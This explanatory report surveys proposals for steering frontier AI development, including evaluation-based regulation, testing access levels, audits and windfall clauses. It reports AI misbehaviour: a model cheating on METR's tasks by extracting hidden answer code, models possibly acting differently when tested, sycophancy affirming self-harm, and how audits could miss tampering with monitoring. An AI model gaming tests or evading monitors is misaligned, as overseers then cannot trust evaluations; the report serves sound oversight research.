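# Steering AI Development: Evaluation-Based Regulation, Differential Technological Development and Windfall Clauses

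## What problem are these three proposals meant to solve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an experiment, whereas older systems mostly did a single job. A developer is a company or other organization that trains frontier models. There are few developers because training these models takes scarce researchers, a great deal of data and enormous computing power.

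Definitions of a frontier AI model differ. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines it as a model that comes close to or exceeds the average capability of the best existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose a severe threat to public safety. Under the first definition, a model can stop counting as frontier when stronger models appear, even if it is still dangerous because it can help someone build a weapon.

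Much of the argument is about transformative AI, which these models may lead to. The term means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Steam power, railways and factory machinery made people far richer in the long run, but O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Windfall Clause* that the wealth went at first to a few countries and individuals. O'Keefe and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to bring historically unprecedented growth and concentration of wealth, but they found the possibility too plausible to rule out.

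### Why private decisions may go badly

Private companies make most of the important decisions about AI development, including what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. In most industries this works tolerably well, since customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages and regulators set minimum standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the same pressures act on AI companies, but more weakly. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often its makers cannot either. AI may also harm people who neither make nor use it, cautious companies may lose ground to rivals, and the gains may go to a few owners.

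Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people outside a transaction, because they do not bear the losses themselves. Economists call such harm a negative externality. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. Askell and colleagues expect many harms from AI to follow this pattern. A biased program for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, who had no say in buying it. If AI erodes trust in online sources, the damage is too diffuse for anyone to hold one company liable.

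The mismatch is worse when the potential harm is very large. Shevlane and colleagues consider harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a small risk of causing $500 billion of damage. It can lose at most $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to account for the other $400 billion, and an insurer may be no better able to pay. Future generations might also bear some of the harm, but they cannot sue.

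Developers care about more than money, and Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case that they do not find plausible. But good intentions have less influence when a rival is close behind. If the first company to market can secure the customers, the data and the best researchers, every month of testing increases the risk of losing them to a rival. When one company cuts its safety work to gain speed, its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. All of them end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products.

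A hypothetical game between two developers, A and B, illustrates the logic. Each chooses care or haste but cannot control the other's choice. Each cell lists A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B chooses care | B chooses haste |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A chooses haste** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between care and haste. If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from haste. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from care and 2 from haste. A does better with haste in both cases, and B is in the same position. Both therefore choose haste and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise of care does best by breaking its own.

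Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether AI development has this structure. The numbers are based on the assumption that going first brings a sizeable reward. But late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that these advantages often outweigh the benefits of being early. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they generally don't compete by skimping on safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability have already made safety failures expensive. A dilemma of this kind among companies can also benefit the public, as a price war does by lowering prices for shoppers. A race in AI would be different because an unsafe product can injure people who never bought it.

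Even without an accident or a race, AI could concentrate income among the people who own capital. If machines take over work that people used to do, more of a company's income goes to its owners and less to wages, and relatively few people own most of the capital. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI markets may have room for only a handful of firms, because large producers have lower costs and because a system that can apply what it learns in one field to others favours a company active in many fields. They concede that economists disagree about this. If skills transfer poorly, for instance, each industry might have its own monopoly, with no single firm dominating them all.

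Proponents of windfall clauses object to extreme concentration of wealth partly because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, and partly because great wealth can buy lasting political influence. Taxes would capture some of the money, but they mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them.

### The three proposals

Under regulation based on capability evaluations, a developer's duties depend on what tests show its models can do. A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform when testers try to get the best results from it, especially at something dangerous such as breaking into computer networks. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards or limits are required. The proposal has no single inventor. Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described an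 early, detailed version in which test results would inform decisions about training, release, security and what to tell outsiders. In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues described the safety standards, reports to regulators and enforcement that regulation would involve, because they judged that self-regulation would probably not be enough.

Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it, so that the protective ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, for example by developing vaccines and sensors before biological weapons. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink,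 Hobbs and colleagues added safety technologies and less risky substitutes to the defences worth speeding up. The approach assumes that someone can tell in time which technologies will reduce risk.

A windfall clause is a binding promise that a company, called the signatory, makes in advance to give away part of any profits that reach an extreme level. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *windfall clause* also credits this idea to Bostrom, who suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, might go to all of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues developed the proposal at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and used 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, as a rough threshold for a windfall. A clause has no effect if profits never reach that level, or if they go to a company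 that did not sign.

### What each proposal does to the game

According to Askell and colleagues, developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another to do so, expect a good result if everyone is careful, lose little by being the only careful one, gain little by being the only hasty one, and expect a bad result if everyone is hasty. Each proposal alters some of these five conditions, and a single change to the invented numbers can illustrate how.

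| Version of the game | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | care 3, haste 4 | care 1, haste 2 | haste |
| Penalty of 2 on haste | care 3, haste 2 | care 1, haste 0 | care |
| 1.5 taken from a lone winner | care 3, haste 2.5 | care 1, haste 2 | whatever the rival does |
| Protection raises mutual haste to 2.5 | care 3, haste 4 | care 1, haste 2.5 | haste |

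The penalty represents regulation, and it is the only change of the three that makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. In the original game, haste brings 1 more than care in both columns, so any penalty above 1 would be enough. But a developer weighs the penalty it expects. If the regulator caught haste only half the time, a penalty of 2 would average 1, and the developer would have no reason to prefer care. The effectiveness of this kind of regulation is therefore limited by how well tests and inspections reveal who has been careless.

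A windfall clause that takes 1.5 from a lone winner cuts the prize from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 that two careful developers each receive. It doesn't change a developer's payoffs against a hasty rival, because the developer cannot win alone, and haste still yields 2 while care yields 1. Care is therefore better only if the rival is careful too. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, care is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and haste is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. A bigger levy would lower that threshold, but no levy on lone winners can make care the better choice for two developers who already expect haste from each other.

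The example also overstates the clause's benefits a little. An actual windfall clause would base payments on the size of the profit, so a careful winner would owe as much as a reckless one with the same profit. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it mainly to spread wealth, and any reduction in the pressure to race would be a by-product.

When both developers choose haste, protective technology raises the result for each from 2 to 2.5. Both still choose haste, and its advantage over care against a hasty rival grows from 1 to 1.5 because the shared outcome is less bad. That would be a poor reason to go without protection, because the people who gain most from a vaccine or a repaired security flaw are members of the public, whose losses are not in the table.

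### What the game leaves out

The largest omission is the public. If outsiders lost 10 whenever both developers were hasty, the developers would still make the same choices. The public's interests can also diverge completely from the industry's. If protection raised the developers' payoff from mutual haste to 3, they would no longer face a dilemma, but everyone else might still be at risk.

Real companies also vary in how careful they are, can neglect safety unintentionally, and cannot always see what their rivals are doing. Because they interact repeatedly, a developer that cuts corners can expect others to retaliate later, which usually helps. Askell and colleagues therefore think that modelling the problem as a game played once makes it look harder than it is. But they add that if progress is very rapid, there may be too few rounds for retaliation to matter.

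*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with more players and with uncertainty, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. At 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

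Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. The same cut makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. With *μ* and *e* both set to 1, two teams run a 50% chance of disaster and five teams run an 80% chance. Halve the enmity and the risk with two teams falls to nothing. These percentages come from the assumptions and are no forecast, but they show how sharply numbers and hostility can matter. (Researchers have since put a windfall clause into race models too.)

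In this model, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If the two teams in the example could see each other's skill, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is a problem for regulation by evaluation, since developers could use published test scores to see how close the race is. Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their intentions and conduct, because openness builds trust. The two positions are compatible if knowing a rival's skill makes the race more dangerous but knowing how careful the rival is makes it safer. In that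 case, a regulator might do well to publish whether a developer has met its duties and keep the detailed scores private.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume a race with a finish line and one winner, but AI companies may instead compete endlessly to stay slightly ahead. Neither their model nor the two-developer game is evidence of how companies actually behave, which became a practical question in 2026 with the calls for a slower pace.

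## How would regulation based on capability evaluations work?

A regulator can only penalize carelessness that it can detect. Shevlane and colleagues argued that detecting it requires testing the models themselves, because developers do not choose a model's abilities one by one. Models pick up skills during training, including some that their developers neither wanted nor expected.

The plan combines capability evaluations with propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. A model that can write attack software is dangerous if criminals can get it to help them or if it might launch an attack unprompted. Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if it has the abilities needed to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Before releasing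 such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very good evidence about the model's tendencies.

The results of both kinds of test feed into a risk assessment that governs the developer's main decisions. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models and tries to predict what the large one will be able to do. If the results are worrying, it can delay the run, change the training methods or settle for a weaker model. Before release, it decides who may use the model and under what restrictions, and it begins with a small release. The assessment also determines how closely the developer guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards.

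Developers would also warn regulators and one another about serious findings. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that, to avoid intensifying a race, a developer might tell its rivals only that a model has passed some high threshold and withhold the details until release.

### Why regulate by ability?

Many rules for AI depend on how people use it. The draft EU AI Act available to Shevlane and colleagues listed "high-risk" applications. This approach makes sense for a program that sorts job applicants, but it works less well for general-purpose models, because a model sold as a homework tutor may be as useful to a hacker as one sold to security firms.

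Another option is to regulate models by size. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that particular abilities can improve suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. A size limit would therefore burden some large models that are harmless and miss some small ones that are dangerous.

Capability-based rules help little when a model does harm because it is incompetent, as when it gives a patient the wrong diagnosis. Rules about medical use would address that better. Testing one model also reveals little about harms that depend mainly on the surrounding economy or political system. Anderljung and colleagues worry that regulators with the power to list dangerous capabilities would overreach by continually lengthening the list.

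### If-then commitments

Such rules usually take the form of if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company can adopt a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose one.

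Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for example more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model reaches this threshold, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not keep the model.

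People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain a given ability can accept the same commitment to add safeguards if it does. Those who expect the ability next year expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests. The commitment also gives developers a list of safeguards to start building now.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the conditions for some of these commitments have already been met. It imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their makers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause now. Nobody had made such a promise, but the example suggests that people get used to behaviour they would once have found alarming, which is a reason to write thresholds down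 early. But early thresholds may be poor, and Karnofsky himself expects that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Regulators will therefore have to revise thresholds, and they should probably not leave this to a developer that is about to cross one.

### One threshold from start to finish

Suppose a regulator is worried about attacks on water companies. All the numbers in this example are invented.

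Evaluation begins with a description of how the harm could occur. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes how developers consult experts about possible threats and then write detailed scenarios. In one such scenario, someone with ordinary office IT skills uses a model to break into a regional water company's network and shut off its pumps. The experts think this person would almost always fail today, because they could not find an unknown flaw in the company's software or move through its network unnoticed.

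Nobody can test this on a real water company, so the regulator needs a substitute task. The easiest check is to compare the new model with an older one that testers have already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can stop. Otherwise they can test the skills whose absence holds attackers back, or simulate a large part of the attack. Simple tests are mainly useful for ruling out danger, because a model that fails one is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing one proves little. The new model is good at finding software flaws, so the regulator asks for a simulation. Testers build a sealed replica of a water company's network and give the model 100 separate attempts to reach the pump controls, using instructions that a novice could write.

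The regulator sets the threshold before the test begins. Its experts believe that a model would be dangerous in practice if it succeeded in 40% of attempts, so the regulator sets the limit at 20% to allow for abilities that the test misses. Karnofsky recommends such a buffer so that safeguards are required while a model is still approaching the dangerous level.

Next comes elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability. The version meant for the public succeeds in only 2 of 100 attempts, mostly because it refuses to try. Users often find ways around refusals, so this score doesn't reliably show what the model can do. The testers switch to a version without refusal training, give it standard hacking tools, and get 9 successes. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on a small set of solved hacking exercises, and it succeeds 14 times. They also check that the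 flaws in the replica are new, so that the model cannot have memorized the answers.

A result of 3 or 45 would make the decision easy. At 3, the developer could release the model without special restrictions. At 45, it would need safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with attacks, and a team of outside experts would try to get past them. If the experts succeeded, the developer might be able to offer the model to vetted customers only. If no safeguard is reliable enough, Anderljung and colleagues say the developer should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

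### Who has to prove what?

Fourteen successes is below the limit of 20, but the result of any 100 attempts depends partly on luck. With 95% confidence, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the model is over or under the limit, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

| Successes in 100 attempts | If the regulator must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
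|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | release | release |
| 12 to 28 | release | safeguards or a halt |
| 29 or more | safeguards or a halt | safeguards or a halt |

More attempts would narrow the range in the middle row. If the model succeeded 56 times in 400, the rate would still be 14%, but the range would shrink to about 11% to 18%, and the developer could claim to have shown that the model is under the limit. The developer still wouldn't know whether better tools or cleverer fine-tuning could raise the rate. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, so a regulator that demanded certainty would ban everything. A workable rule has to specify how much elicitation effort is enough.

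The burden of proof also affects how much testing gets done. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from not knowing what the model can do, because any doubt counts in the developer's favour. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, it has a reason to pay for more testing, though it still has no reason to help the model do well on the tests.

Anderljung and colleagues propose a compromise for when evaluation results are inconclusive. The developer could release the model but would keep its weights away from high-risk parties and watch carefully for new techniques that make it more dangerous. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared within a set period, such as 12 months, the regulator could drop the restrictions. This is reasonable when the developer can withdraw the model at short notice, but not when the weights are public, since nobody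 can recall them.

Suppose the regulator accepts the compromise, and six months later the developer wants to update the model so that it can work for days at a time and keep notes. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter version of the assessment about every three months and before any large update, so the testers run the simulation again with the new features. They count 31 successes, which is enough to require safeguards regardless of who bears the burden of proof. The developer must install them or abandon the update.

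### Who comes under the rules?

The water example depends on the regulator having the power to demand a test. A law must first specify which developers it covers, and capability is an awkward criterion for that because someone would have to test every model to find out which ones need testing. Some duties also begin before training, when there is no model to test.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids both problems. Developers plan it in advance, and it leaves little to argue about. Anderljung and colleagues give 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a possible threshold, and they estimated in 2023 that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. Any developer that can afford such a run can afford to comply, while university researchers and small companies would be exempt.

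Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years and escape the rule, although it would be just as dangerous. Lawmakers could lower the threshold by a formula, but developers now also improve models in ways that early compute rules did not count. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards after its initial training, and to letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Another loophole is that a developer can publish a model just below the threshold and somebody else can train it further.

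Revenue is just as easy to check, and a rule based on it spares start-ups that could not pay for compliance. But revenue measures the company rather than the model. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a dangerous model and be exempt, while a large software firm with a mediocre model would be covered.

Of the possible criteria for deciding which AI systems to regulate, measured capability is closest to what the law is meant to address. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the definition adjusts as the field advances. It would still miss a specialized model that was dangerous in biology but poor at everything else. According to Brundage and colleagues, thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are popular in law because they are easier to administer and companies can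 predict whether the rules will apply to them. The weaknesses of these proxies matter less if they only determine who must run the tests, and the test results determine what happens next.

### Who tests, and with what access?

Shevlane and colleagues consider a developer's own testing irreplaceable because its staff know the model best and have complete access to it. But the developer would save money if the model scored low. Independent auditors and outside researchers bring other methods and have less of a stake in the result. Government testers do not depend on developers for their income, and they may have information about threats that a state will not share with a private firm. All of these groups are short of staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

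Outsiders also need some tests that developers have never seen. A developer that trains its model on the test questions will get a better score without making the model any safer. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

How much outside evaluators can learn about a model depends on what its developer lets them do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

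| Access level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch off safety filters | Which hazardous topics are in the training data; how well the filters work; broad statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model; see the probability of each word in its answers | How it ran its own tests; the settings and tools of the released version | At least 20 working days |
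| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports; the detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 would make sense when the decision to release depends on the result. In the water example, testers with AL1 access would have stopped at 9 successes because they could not fine-tune the model, and 9 is low enough to prove safety in the table above. With AL2 access they would have reached 14, which is too high. If a regulator sets a threshold without specifying the access level, the developer can influence whether a model passes by choosing how much access to give testers.

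Developers have some good reasons to limit outside testers' access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, for example, and a list of weaknesses in its filters would be useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage most of this risk by using confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, and by letting testers work through a controlled connection so that the weights never leave the company's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible. In practice, outsiders have often had less time than even AL1 requires. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 had about a week.

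### What can an audit vouch for?

An accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues note that the company may, for example, use a riskier model internally, loosen a filter after the test, or protect its public product well but leave the weights exposed on another server. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions about safety.

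One auditing scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Assurance level | What auditors do | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spend weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed models |
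| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the tested model is the released one | $1 million or more | Problems in whatever they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models and records | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
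| 4, very high | Check hardware and tamper-evident records continuously, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In the water example, level 1 auditors could question the model but not fine-tune it, so they might find the 9 successes and miss the 14. Level 2 auditors would have deeper access, which could reveal the 14 and let them confirm that customers were getting the model the auditors had tested. Level 3 would be needed to rule out a major secret training run. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat, so it might be needed if rival countries ever agreed on common limits.

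Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, but they thought both could become feasible by 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues are less sure who should pay for audits. Philanthropists and AI companies fund them today, and an auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, as some financial auditors were before the 2008 crisis. Insurers might be better funders because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. A levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator could also work. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives perform, and they do not recommend any of them yet.

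## How much can an evaluation tell a regulator?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. If a model breaks into a replica network 14 times in 100 attempts, it is able to do so, but failing every time would be much weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions, better tools or a little more training might have let it succeed.

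In CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests, models look for software flaws and exploit them. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Later, Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A regulator that relied on the original result would have underestimated the model's first-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

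Running the original test more times would not have revealed this, because extra runs only measure more precisely what a model does with the tools it already has.

Successes also need interpretation. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but its success rate against real networks may differ. A real network may be harder to attack because people are defending it, or easier because it has weaknesses that the testers left out.

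The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, including staff of leading developers. It similarly concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily a version of GPT-4o agreed with users, to the point of affirming self-harm in some cases.

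### What a reassuring result takes for granted

Treating a failed attempt as evidence of safety requires several assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three that apply to existing models, and they consider all three easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm by a model acting on its own.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
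| Testers have considered every route to serious harm | Perhaps defensible, but difficult if the attacker is a government | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people do not |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the real one | Perhaps defensible if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear, because a model may not need the skill that the test measures |
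| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps defensible if testers have tools that attackers lack | Unclear, because testers would have to get close to the model's true limit |

The second assumption could easily be false in the water company example. The replica network tests whether a model can find software flaws and move between computers. A model that was poor at both might still persuade an employee to reveal a password, and the test would not detect that danger.

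Misuse is easier to assess because testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. They have an advantage if, unlike the public, they can fine-tune the model and use a version without refusal training. But they lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Whether a finding that a model is safe from misuse holds up therefore depends partly on how well the company protects its servers. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a government's hackers, whose abilities are secret.

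When a model acts on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to compare it with. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Predicting what the next model will be able to do requires seven assumptions. Testers must know what threats it could pose and which weaker abilities have to appear before the dangerous ones. Their tests must measure those weaker abilities properly, and their elicitation must be good enough to reveal them. The gap between the weaker and the dangerous abilities must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Someone must also track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms, and the resulting forecasts must be accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers have to report honestly. They do not think anyone can currently justify the assumptions about the order of abilities or the gap between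 them.

Recent measurements show how quickly such a gap could close. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks by how long human experts would need to complete them, and estimates the longest tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that AISI's estimate of how long this task length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a regulator tested every three months, the task length would grow by about 30% between tests at the slower rate and 56% at the faster one, so the faster rate would require a safety margin almost twice as large. Two newer models then beat both trends, although AISI does not treat its fitted curve as a forecast.

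Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and outside experts to review both. For high-risk systems, they would halt development if the reasons were inadequate, even if no test had found anything alarming. Disclosure would be a fairly small burden and would make weak reasoning easier to spot. The halt is a much larger demand. They believe several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so strict enforcement could stop frontier development altogether. A regulator could require disclosure without adopting the halt.

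### When is an imperfect test better than none?

Barnett and Thiergart still think evaluations are worth running. AISI takes a similar position in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It considers the science too young to certify a model as safe, but thinks independent tests can check a company's claims, find weak safeguards while there is time to fix them, and give governments some warning.

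Whether an imperfect test is an improvement depends on what the regulator would do without it. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, that a test flags 12 of those 20 with no false alarms, and that safeguards work perfectly.

| Rule | Dangerous models without safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards required | 20 | 0 |
| Safeguards on models that the test flags | 8 | 0 |
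| Safeguards on every model | 0 | 80 |

Compared with requiring nothing, the test is clearly worthwhile, because it leaves 8 dangerous models unprotected instead of 20. Compared with protecting every model, it saves the cost of safeguarding 88 models but leaves 8 dangerous ones unprotected. That is worthwhile only if the average harm from an unprotected dangerous model is less than 11 times the cost of safeguarding one model. This might be true of a model that gives bad tax advice, but it is very unlikely for one that could help cause thousands of deaths. For the worst harms, a regulator therefore has much better reason to use a test to add precautions than to remove them.

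Precautions have costs as well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary but waiting for clear evidence can leave a risk unaddressed. Barnett and Thiergart, like Karnofsky, want a safety margin below the dangerous level, and they would halt development at that margin until the developer had a principled case for safety. They expect pressure against a halt once a model crosses a threshold, because the company will want a quick fix and someone will point out that the science of evaluation is too immature to justify a delay.

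A quick test can do harm if it replaces a thorough one. AISI begins with automated tests that take a few days. If these produce a worrying or surprising result, it moves on to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and then to several weeks of deeper testing by experts, sometimes with studies of human users. A dangerous model that looks ordinary in the first round may never get the later tests. AISI says it is still an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones. A regulator could check by putting a few models with unremarkable first-round results through the full process.

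### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR uses a 50% success rate, so a ten-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The model may need much less time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

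METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's final score depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
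|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to doing the work, which is little use to a customer whose problem has no hidden answer. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as robust.

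METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

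Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 100 hours. Sol would be under it by two of the scoring methods and over it by the third, so the regulator could not justify declaring the model either safe or dangerous on this evidence. It could reasonably order a new test with the loopholes closed and keep any existing restrictions until the results arrived. It could also require testers to choose the scoring method in advance, so that a developer could not wait for the scores and then argue for the method that suited it.

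The cheating would also justify closer monitoring, whatever the model's time horizon. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents inside the company. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have made the model better at avoiding detection. A regulator should therefore not relax its rules just because detected violations fall.

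### Three successes in ten

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test much like the water company example. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

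The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

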